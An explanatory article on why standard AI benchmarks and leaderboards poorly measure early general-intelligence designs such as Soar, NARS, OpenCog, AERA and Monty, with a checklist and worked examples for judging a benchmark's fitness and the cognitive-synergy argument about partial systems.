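# Testing early general-intelligence designs: why standard benchmarks miss them and how to build tests from a system's own theory

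## Early general-intelligence designs and the benchmarks used to judge them

Artificial intelligence researchers usually measure progress with standard benchmarks. A standard benchmark is a fixed, public set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to rank many AI systems in one table. The best score so far is called the state of the art. These rankings work badly for researchers who are taking their own route to a generally intelligent machine and whose systems are unfinished or run only at a small scale, because such systems do poorly on the usual tasks or cannot attempt them at all. Since about 2006, researchers have argued over how to test these designs fairly while still making it possible for them to fail.

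### How a benchmark table works

The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a current example. Version 5 combines nine sets of tasks in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each group supplies a quarter of the final score. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In FrontierCode, the model makes changes to real open-source programs, and the grade depends on whether a maintainer would accept them. In AA-Briefcase, the model works on simulated business projects with thousands of source files and produces finished documents. The firm tests every model under the same conditions, with plain instructions and no worked examples, and publishes its prompts, weights and known limitations.

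The result is a ranked list. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a separate table for office work, each row gives the maker, the model, a score, a margin of error and a release date. In autumn 2026 the top three models there scored within ten points of one another, with margins of about 26 points either way, so their order meant little.

Such a table is most obviously useful for comparing systems that have done the same tasks under the same rule. It also lets other people repeat the measurement. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) warned that when researchers leave the agent, the tasks or the surroundings vague, they may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can duplicate or compare with other work. A table also protects against empty claims, because someone other than the developer has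 chosen the benchmark's tasks, whereas developers choose what to show in their own demonstrations.

That protection has to be maintained, because developers can tune a system to tasks they have seen. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 60% of the Index now rested on private test sets or held-out answers, so "public" increasingly describes the Index's method and scores more than its questions. Tests also become less useful once models saturate them, meaning that scores bunch near the top and no longer distinguish the models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, for this reason. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

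### Designs meant to become general

A narrow system is a program for one task or a small family of tasks. Adams and colleagues give IBM's Deep Blue as the classic example. The program beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. An early general design is an incomplete or small-scale system that its builders intend to grow into a general intelligence. The builders have a theory of the system, which is their account of its mechanisms and the abilities that should follow from them. Five designs will serve as examples.

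Soar rests on the idea that one set of memories and decision procedures, fixed across tasks, can support human-like thought. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) presents Soar as an attempt at the unified theory of cognition that Allen Newell had called for. It is meant to eventually handle everything from routine chores to open-ended problems, and to learn as it does so.

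NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of Pei Wang at Temple University, is designed to reason when knowledge and computing time are always limited. *DriftScript* (2026) describes its logic as treating every belief as uncertain and open to revision. The system is meant to develop the ability to learn from its own experience in any domain.

OpenCog, a project led by Ben Goertzel, combines several kinds of learning, reasoning and memory that all use one shared network of knowledge, the Atomspace. Its developers rely on the interaction among these parts, which they call "cognitive synergy" in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), to bring the system to human-level intelligence and beyond.

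AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, starts from a small "seed" of code and builds models of its surroundings and of itself. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) aim to build machines that can learn unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar environments after they leave the laboratory. They report a prototype that learned by observation to hold real-time dialogue with people.

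Monty is modeled on the cortical column, a repeating circuit in the mammalian brain. Each of its "learning modules" stores an object as a set of features at locations and learns by moving a sensor over the object, much as a person can learn what a coffee cup is like by moving one finger over it. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) intend the design to eventually do whatever the human neocortex can do.

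A design is called "early" here if it is still far from general intelligence, whatever its age. Monty is new, and the OpenCog team is partway through a rewrite called Hyperon. But Soar has been in use since 1983, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its manual, so a critic may fairly ask how long a design can be called early.

The five designs also have different goals. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online overview last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) sorts projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce. NARS and AERA start from a general principle, while Soar and OpenCog start from a collection of mental functions. Another group copies the structure of the brain, and Monty belongs there, though the overview does not list it. Wang adds that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. If so, there is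 no reason to expect the five to show their first progress on the same tasks.

### Architecture, prior content and learning

Even when an early general design is tested, the score can be hard to trace to the design. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2009) explains why with a diagram of a system that takes in perceptions and sends out actions. The system has three parts: the architecture, which is the processes and basic forms of representation that stay the same for every task; the content that programmers put in; and the content that the system has learned from experience.

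Suppose a Soar agent has to build a tower of blocks at a certain spot in a toy task. Soar's architecture supplies a cycle in which the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and applies it. This cycle contains no knowledge of blocks, so a programmer adds a rule that proposes moving any clear block off the block beneath it and onto the table, and perhaps a second rule that rejects the move if the block already belongs to the tower. These rules are programmed content. With practice, the agent may also form its own rules, which are learned content. An observer sees only the combined effect of the architecture, the programmed content and the learned content, and the agent's success may be due mostly to the programmer's two rules.

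Laird and colleagues warn that good behaviour can reflect clever engineering of the content more than any property of the system. Their example is a programme sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which compared four architectures on a few tasks in a single domain. One lesson was that controlling for content supplied in advance is both important and difficult. Conversely, a sound architecture with little content will score badly.

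For testing, a practical definition of prior content is the knowledge a system already has when the test begins, whether a programmer wrote it or the system learned it in earlier training. By this definition, nearly everything a trained language model brings to a benchmark is prior content, although much of it would count as learned in the 2009 diagram.

Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment. Adaptivity is how fast its skill grows on tasks that are new to it, and how little experience it needs to improve. The Intelligence Index mainly measures skill. Even in AA-Briefcase, whose projects span several simulated weeks, a model does each task in a separate run and does not carry over the work it submitted before.

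### How the question of evaluation arose

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. During the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field turned to problems in particular domains, where it could show results. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper for a symposium on AI and cognitive science, Wang (2006) called this shift a mistake. He granted that the work was sound and valuable, but thought it missed the capacity to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, which in his view separates a mind from an ordinary computer program.

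Wang concluded from this that a system should be judged by what it can learn to do, whereas a fixed set of problems shows only what it can do now. Human infants start with similar innate capacities, so a child's performance at a certain age is some evidence of how well the child learns. AI systems have no such common starting point, and once the test problems are fixed, an engineer can build a program that solves only those problems. Wang therefore proposed measuring how much a system's problem-solving ability changes over time.

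The argument is a good reason not to read too much into a high score, but it is a weaker defense of a design with a low one. The fact that a narrow program can pass a test without being general does not imply that a general system can fail the same test without the failure counting against it. That claim needs a separate argument.

In the same year about 40 researchers met for a workshop on "artificial general intelligence", their name for the field's original aim, and a yearly conference began in 2008. In October 2008 John Laird and Pat Langley held a workshop on evaluation at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, with Goertzel among the participants. In the resulting paper, Laird and colleagues wrote that evaluation in the field had been "weak", with few comparisons between systems, few tests of specific claims, and no shared procedures or testbeds. The participants worked on how researchers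 should state claims about a system so that an experiment can check them, and deliberately did not propose tests themselves.

A second workshop followed in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009, and that October a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. In the group's report, Adams and colleagues called the lack of a common framework for collaboration and comparison the greatest impediment to progress. They offered seven scenarios as milestones. In one, a system would have to learn video games that its developers had never seen. In another, a robot would have to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee.

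The Knoxville group acknowledged weaknesses in its own proposal. A long list of tasks encourages what the group called the "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one for each task. The group also doubted that any single competition could cover the roadmap, because each decision about which tasks come first would suit some approaches better than others. It wanted shared tests, but conceded that the systems had no agreed path in common and that every research programme could produce a slightly different list of requirements for a general system. The group found no obvious way to turn the scenarios into a precise measure of progress, and the 2026 version of Wang's overview still reports no consensus on how to measure the intelligence of a computer system.

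### Where things stand in December 2026

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now lead nearly all standard benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that Anthropic model first of 74 on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The order varies by component. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on scientific research tasks and on a trial benchmark of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, where it scores 79 points to Fable's 75.

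Every other design is now compared with these models, and the comparison is harsher than it was in 2006. Defenders of a general design could then point out that the leader on any given benchmark was a narrow system, such as Deep Blue, which only played chess. A model that leads or nearly leads in physics, programming and office work at once is not narrow in that sense, however adaptive it may or may not be.

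It is also risky to argue for an alternative design by pointing to what the leading systems cannot yet do. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) expected that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and they listed weakness in the systematic multi-step reasoning that scientific research requires as one of the models' limitations. Three years later, the Intelligence Index regularly includes multi-step research tasks, and language models compete for first place on them.

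Some builders do not seek this contest. Clay and colleagues call their approach complementary to deep learning, the neural-network method behind language models, and would leave problems such as predicting the structure of proteins to it. Such builders can respond to a poor result by saying that the benchmark measures something their system is not yet meant to do. That may well be true, but the builder of a design that will never work could say the same.

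One solution is a theory-specific test, whose tasks and pass marks follow from the theory of one system or family of systems. But a builder who sets the test can choose one that the system is bound to pass. This raises two questions. Is a low score on a standard benchmark evidence against an early general design? If not, what result would be?

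## Checking whether an existing benchmark can register the design

A low score is evidence against a design only to the extent that a good design would have scored higher. Suppose a sound early general design has a 99% chance of scoring below 5% on an expert examination, and a worthless design is certain to score that low. An evaluator who sees a score below 5% then learns almost nothing about which of the two designs produced it. Such a benchmark cannot register the design, because the builders could improve the architecture a good deal without raising the score. An evaluator can usually discover this before running the benchmark by studying the questions and the scoring rule.

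### How much of the score depends on knowledge

Many benchmark questions are hard because they require facts that few people know. An early general design usually starts with little knowledge, so it will fail such questions however well it reasons or learns. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from knowledge, which is hard to tell from the benchmark's name.

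Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed 18 scales to measure what benchmark questions demand. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above. Five scales cover knowledge of natural, social, applied and formal science, and of everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning. The other two cover how long a question takes a competent person and how unlikely it is to have appeared before, features that make a question harder without calling for more ability. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people.

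A question's ratings make up its demand profile, and each AI system gets a matching ability profile. A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on questions where no other demand is higher. In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and the surplus on the third cannot make up for that. If the second scale is knowledge of natural science and the third is logical reasoning, a strong reasoner will probably fail a question that requires hardly any reasoning. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, reports that predictions based on such profiles were right about 88% of the time for models like GPT-4o.

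In the *Nature* version, which has the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) profiled twelve more benchmarks that people cite in debates over whether language models can reason. Six of them show how widely the demands vary.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems | Around 1 | Mostly 0 to 1 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Low | Elementary, always below 3 |
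| MATH500 | Mathematical problem-solving | 2 to 3 | Some formal mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert biology, physics and chemistry | Around 3 | Up to the top levels |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in hundreds of disciplines | Around 3 | Higher than the reasoning demand |
| USAMO 2025 | Six olympiad proofs | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 in formal science |

GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis dropped, is the harder subset of GPQA. The extra difficulty comes mainly from the knowledge needed, and its questions require slightly less reasoning than those in the full set. A system that reasons well but knows no chemistry would get little credit on GPQA Diamond, while its lack of specialist knowledge would hardly matter on GSM8K.

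Among the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Reasoning improved most in models that work through a problem step by step, including some small ones. So even among language models, a small system can do badly on knowledge for reasons that have little to do with how it reasons, and most early general designs are small.

The scales were made for people and language models, so a task with a low rating still assumes a good deal. A word problem about sharing apples makes almost no knowledge demand by this measure, but a system that starts from nothing does not know what an apple is or what "each" means. A high knowledge demand is therefore a good reason to set a benchmark aside, but a benchmark with a low demand may still be unsuitable.

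*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, is a useful test case because its scores rose so much. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is still large. The early 8% score was therefore not proof that language models were a dead end.

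The rise in language models' scores shows that a score near zero on an expert exam is weak evidence about where an approach will end up. It does not make it more likely that other designs, such as Soar or NARS, would improve from a similar starting point. An evaluator who still wants to use the exam could take the refined version, HLE-Diamond, check how much knowledge its reasoning questions need, and then report the reasoning half separately from the knowledge half.

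### Skill at one moment and the rate of learning

A benchmark that needs little knowledge may still measure only skill. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. The score then doesn't show how well the system copes with anything new. People are misled because they reason from the human case. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the same ability lets them learn many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may have come from its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

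Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill. The definition has four other terms. The *scope* is the range of tasks considered. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, and *experience* is what it goes through while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is, roughly, how far the test situations differ from those the system has practised on. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less counts as more intelligent.

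*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word, while granting that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC, the benchmark that accompanies the definition, is tied so closely to one kind of abstract visual puzzle that it may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Neither objection justifies inferring adaptivity from a single skill score.

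*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) uses S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that ability is changing. In this scheme, S(t) is skill and S′(t) is much closer to intelligence. An ordinary program always gives the same output for the same input, so S(t) is constant and S′(t) is zero. In conventional machine learning, S(t) rises during training and levels off, so S′(t) starts positive and falls toward zero. NARS is supposed to keep learning for as long as it runs, and Wang treats its S′(t) as roughly constant.

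An evaluator cannot calculate S′(t) from a single score. Suppose a system scores 30 after two units of experience. It may have started at 30 and learned nothing, or started at 0 and gained 15 per unit. Wang points out that IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, which makes it a kind of rate. Computer systems don't share a starting point as children do, so the evaluator has to measure where each one starts.

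A worked example shows how misleading one reading can be. System A has a fixed score of 90. System B starts at 20 and gains 5 points per unit of experience. In symbols:

- S_A(t) = 90, so S′_A(t) = 0
- S_B(t) = 20 + 5t, so S′_B(t) = 5

A test at t = 2 gives 90 for A and 30 for B, so A would be far ahead in any ranked table. B's score, 20 + 5t, reaches 90 at t = 14, and B is ahead after that.

The example depends on strong assumptions, and the builders of B would be wrong to quote it as a forecast. It treats a unit of experience as the same for both systems, and a gain from 20 to 25 as equal to a gain from 85 to 90. It counts experience only from the start of the test, leaving out the training that brought A to 90. It also assumes that A learns nothing more, although A's developers could train it again. Most importantly, it assumes that B keeps gaining at the same rate, which cannot continue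 past t = 16 if the scale ends at 100, because B would reach 100 at that point.

Suppose a third system, C, also starts at 20 and gains 5 points in its first unit of experience, but each later gain is 10% smaller than the one before. Its gains then add up to at most 50 points, so C never gets past 70.

| Experience (t) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 52.6 |
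| 14 | 90 | 90 | 58.6 |

At t = 2, no realistic test could tell B from C, even though only one of them will ever catch up with A. Measuring a rate once is therefore not enough either. An evaluator needs scores at several points, spread widely enough to show whether the gains are shrinking.

Wang calls a test *dynamic* if it measures the rate of improvement and *static* if it takes a single score. Most standard benchmarks are static. An evaluator can sometimes make a static benchmark dynamic by letting the system learn from part of the material and testing it repeatedly on the rest, but the results are then no longer comparable with the published scores, which came from a different procedure.

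### Whether the system can take the test

A benchmark also fixes what the system has to perceive and how it has to respond. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes any agent by its percepts, internal states and actions. Benchmarks for language models don't specify the internal states, but the percepts are text, sometimes with pictures, and the action is nearly always to write an answer.

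Even a language model can score low partly because it doesn't do what the test requires. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two older OpenAI models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, got 10% and 16% of the questions right. Both lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they often repeated the question instead of answering it. The percentages don't show how much this lowered their scores.

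Some early general designs are completely mismatched with existing benchmarks. NARS takes input in its own formal language, Narsese. Wang judged ARC unsuitable for NARS because the puzzles are entirely visual, even though his idea of intelligence overlaps with Chollet's. He also considers it pointless to use human problems to test a robot whose sensors and limbs differ completely from a person's. Monty has a similar difficulty with photographs because they contain no physical object for its sensor to move over. An evaluator could slide a small window across a photograph of a cup, but Monty would then learn the layout of the flat image rather than the shape of the cup.

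A better connection to existing benchmarks would not help Monty much either. Most of the 20 benchmarks Zhou and colleagues profiled require no spatial or physical reasoning, the area Monty's theory addresses most fully. All 20 were text-based and reflect what AI conferences published in 2024. More than a third of the questions came from one of them, MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

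Builders often respond to a mismatch by adding a translator, for example a language model that turns English questions into Narsese and the replies back into English. The score then measures the translator and the reasoner together. The translator may solve part of the problem while rephrasing it, or it may lose information the reasoner needs. The evaluator therefore has to run the translator alone on the same questions, as a baseline, and check a sample of its translations by hand.

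If a system cannot take a test, its entry in the results table should be blank, because a zero would suggest that it tried and failed. But the blank does not count in the design's favor, and it should eventually be filled in. Wang himself says that one way a version of NARS could be more intelligent than another is by having more input and output channels. A system presented by its builders as general ought eventually to handle forms of input they did not plan for, so a growing list of tests it cannot take is a fair criticism of the design.

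### What range of performance the test covers

Scores also depend on whether a test measures the best a system can do or what it does reliably. Most benchmarks for leading models concentrate on the hardest tasks a model can solve. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure what models do reliably. They started from elementary mistakes by language models that people had shared on social media, and wrote new questions that each isolate one simple ability. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

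The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a group of questions as solved only if a model got every variant right on every try, the average for those five fell to 86%. All five could solve every group if allowed several attempts. Across the 18 models, the percentage of groups solved in some attempts was about 8 to 80 points higher than the percentage solved every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

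The result shows that the same system can look nearly perfect or noticeably unreliable on the same questions depending on the scoring rule, so anyone evaluating an early general design has to decide beforehand which kind of performance the system's theory is about. "Easy" in such a test means easy for people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if people could solve it with common sense and at least one of five chosen language models had answered it wrongly. These questions are useful for finding weak spots in language models, but there is no reason to expect them to be easy for NARS, which has neither common sense nor a camera unless someone supplies them.

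A benchmark's range of difficulty can hide a design's progress too. Good and bad versions of a system all score at the bottom if every question is far too hard, and at the top if every question is too easy. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so a score of 27% may mean nothing. To show how capable a system is, the benchmark needs some questions that the system usually solves and some that it usually fails. A benchmark on which leading models reached top scores years ago can therefore be more informative about an early design than the current ones. GSM8K no longer separates the best language models, but it might separate two versions of a system that has just begun to handle simple word problems.

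A longer task can reduce a system's score to the minimum even if it requires no more understanding. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, the rule stays the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves. A system that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete that solution without error only about 36% of the time. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave language models this puzzle and three others. The models' scores collapsed on larger versions, and the paper took this as a sign that they could not reason. Zhou and colleagues profiled the same puzzles and attributed the collapse mainly to length. An evaluator of a slow or error-prone early design should try the short versions first.

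### Whether the test measures what its name promises

The checks so far all concern ways a score can depend on something other than the ability being tested. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test's scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies equally to "reasoning" and "intelligence" in machines.

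Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts examined the rest and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and what its authors claimed.

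For this they treated a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, a definition taken from Raji and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), an earlier critique of benchmark practice that Wang also cites. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Either the task or the metric can make a benchmark invalid.

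Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which can introduce hidden limits. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

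Coding the articles required judgment, and reviewers who coded the same article independently reached only moderate agreement, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, if only about half of benchmark authors give reasons for believing that their test measures what they say, an evaluator of an early general design cannot assume that a benchmark's label is accurate.

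Statistics provide a partial check on whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The scores should also be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If scores on a set of tests all rise together, whatever the tests are supposed to measure, the tests have convergent validity but lack discriminant validity.

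This check has a serious gap for early general designs, because the correlations come from language models with broadly similar construction and training and may not hold for a system built differently. The pattern isn't stable even among language models. Zhou and colleagues describe two such analyses, one of which found three underlying abilities and the other a single general one. Chollet's chess example shows the same problem, since chess skill correlates with general learning ability in people but not in programs. A benchmark can therefore be a valid measure of reasoning for one population of systems but not for a new kind of system.

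A more direct method is to sort a system's failures by cause, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and check whether they come from the ability under test or from something else, such as an unfamiliar answer format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult, so they suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. With a small, inspectable system like NARS or Soar, an evaluator can go further and trace a wrong answer to a missing rule, a bad translation or a faulty inference, of which only the last is likely to be a fault of the architecture.

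### A checklist, and when to use a standard benchmark anyway

An evaluator can put the checks to a benchmark in an afternoon, given a few dozen sample questions and the scoring rule:

- **Knowledge.** Mark every fact a question needs that the system has had no chance to learn. If most questions need one, supply the facts or choose another benchmark.
- **Learning.** Find out whether the system may learn during the test and whether anyone records its score more than once. If not, treat the result as a measure of skill only.
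- **Interface.** Confirm that the system can receive the questions and give the answers. Test any translator by itself.
- **Range.** Run a handful of the easiest and hardest questions. If the system fails or passes them all, the benchmark cannot show progress.
- **Validity.** Read what the benchmark's authors offer as evidence that it measures the named ability, and ask whether that evidence covers systems of this kind.

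The builders should write down their answers to the list before they see the benchmark score. If they go through it after a bad score, they will nearly always find something wrong with the benchmark. They should also apply the same list to any benchmark on which their system does well, because a high score on a test that rewards built-in knowledge is no better evidence for the design than a low score is against it.

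Sometimes a standard benchmark is the right choice. Chollet considers skill at a task a good measure when the system's only purpose is to do that task. A company that wants software to read invoices should compare the candidates on invoices, regardless of the theory behind each one. Wang also accepts comparisons between NARS and other systems on a particular application, provided that people read them as comparisons of skill.

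An existing benchmark is also appropriate when the builders claim that their system can already do what the benchmark measures. If they say it solves grade-school word problems, GSM8K is a fair test of that claim, whatever they hope the system will do later. The same applies if they say it already beats language models at something those models are regularly tested on.

Benchmarks are also useful for comparing two versions of one design. If both versions have the same prior content and training, a difference in their scores probably comes from the change in design, even if both scores are low compared with others in the public table. Wang recommends varied tasks for this purpose, because a change that helps with one kind of task may hurt another.

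Finally, a benchmark may pass every check. The system has the knowledge it needs, it can read the questions and write the answers, and its ability falls within the benchmark's range of difficulty. Its builders also agreed beforehand that the test measures something their design should already do. If the system then does no better than guessing, the result is evidence against the design that the builders have no good reason to dismiss.

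## Whether a half-built general system should score well at all

A builder whose system fails a suitable benchmark can still argue that even a sound general design may do badly on every benchmark until it is nearly complete. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, offered this as a possible explanation for why researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a system was halfway to human-level intelligence, even though they could name plausible tests for a finished one, such as getting through university as a student does. The problem is still open. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly wrote in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that the field lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence.

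### The argument from missing parts

In many complex systems, a small change in construction greatly changes the overall behavior. Goertzel and Wigmore call a property "tricky" if it depends this sensitively on the details of construction, and suggest that general intelligence is tricky when computing power is limited.

Their main reason is *cognitive synergy*, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In their example, a system that needs ten critical components is badly impaired with eight and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They add that the real situation is surely less strict, and that different sets of components could probably lead to the same goal.

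Goertzel later made the idea more precise in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). Two processes are in synergy if each can help the other when it gets stuck. For example, a reasoning process may face far more possible inferences than it can search, and it could use a memory of similar cases to choose which ones to try. In a system that doesn't have the memory yet, the reasoning process stays stuck.

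Synergy explains why a partial system would be weak, but not why a narrow program would always beat it. To explain that, Goertzel and Wigmore need a stronger assumption, *tricky cognitive synergy*, which holds that for any given task, some system much simpler than six of the ten components does the task much better. This could be true because components that have to cooperate are harder to make, or because they have to be more complicated, since each must deal with many others as well as its own problem. The OpenCog team had found that fitting a process tightly into the larger system usually took more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

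If both assumptions hold, a narrow program will beat a half-built general system on any intermediate test. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that builders shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of a general system may be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain. They said they had proved nothing and would welcome a good measure of partial progress.

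The comparison with the brain is weaker than it seems. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, liked the idea of synergy but said the effects of brain damage vary more. Damage to one small area can cause a rare and specific symptom, while damage to any of several areas can impair working memory. People with brain injuries therefore often lose some abilities and keep others, and psychologists can measure the loss reliably even when they can't trace it to a particular process. But an injured adult brain was once complete, so it is an imperfect guide to a half-built machine.

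### An illustration with ten parts

A made-up formula, not taken from Goertzel and Wigmore, shows how much depends on the strength of the synergy. Suppose a system needs ten parts and, with *k* of them in place, scores (*k*/10)^6 on a test where a perfect score is 1. A narrow program scores 0.5 on the same test. If the parts did not depend on each other, the exponent would be 1 and each part would add 0.1.

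| Parts in place | Score with exponent 6 | Score with exponent 1 | Narrow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With an exponent of 6, the narrow program leads until the general system has nine parts in place. With an exponent of 1, the general system ties it at five parts and leads from the sixth. The case for ignoring intermediate results therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured for OpenCog or any similar design.

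Even with exponent 6, the score rises with every part added. Going from six parts to seven multiplies it by about 2.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, the system would answer about 47 correctly with six parts and 118 with seven, too large a difference to be chance. But a ranked table would show the system in last place both times, and a test with a pass mark of 0.5 would show it failing both times.

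The same curve can appear without any synergy. Suppose a task has six steps, the system gets each step right with probability *k*/10, and the evaluator gives credit only if all six are right. The score is again (*k*/10)^6, although every part adds the same amount to the system's reliability at each step. An evaluator who scored the steps separately would see 0.6 at six parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. It recommends using a continuous score where possible and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Before builders blame a score near zero on missing parts, they should rule out the scoring rule as the cause.

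### How developers could game an intermediate test

Goertzel and Wigmore listed four possible tests of partial progress: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game. Some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to general intelligence could pass them. Others suspected that developers could pass each test with a special-purpose system, without making much progress toward general intelligence. Only a long effort by many people to build such systems could settle the matter. In a 2012 roadmap, Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, called the coffee test extremely difficult to cheat.

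Readers of the post suggested ways around the problem. Josh Jordan proposed using the Hutter Prize, a text compression competition. Goertzel replied that minor adjustments to existing compressors would produce small gains, but that dramatic gains might need something like a human mind, with perhaps no feasible steps in between. Russell Wallace said that a measure of generality must combine many different tasks. Goertzel answered that the winner would depend on how the testers weighted the tasks, and that a collection of specialized programs would beat a general system until the general system was rather advanced.

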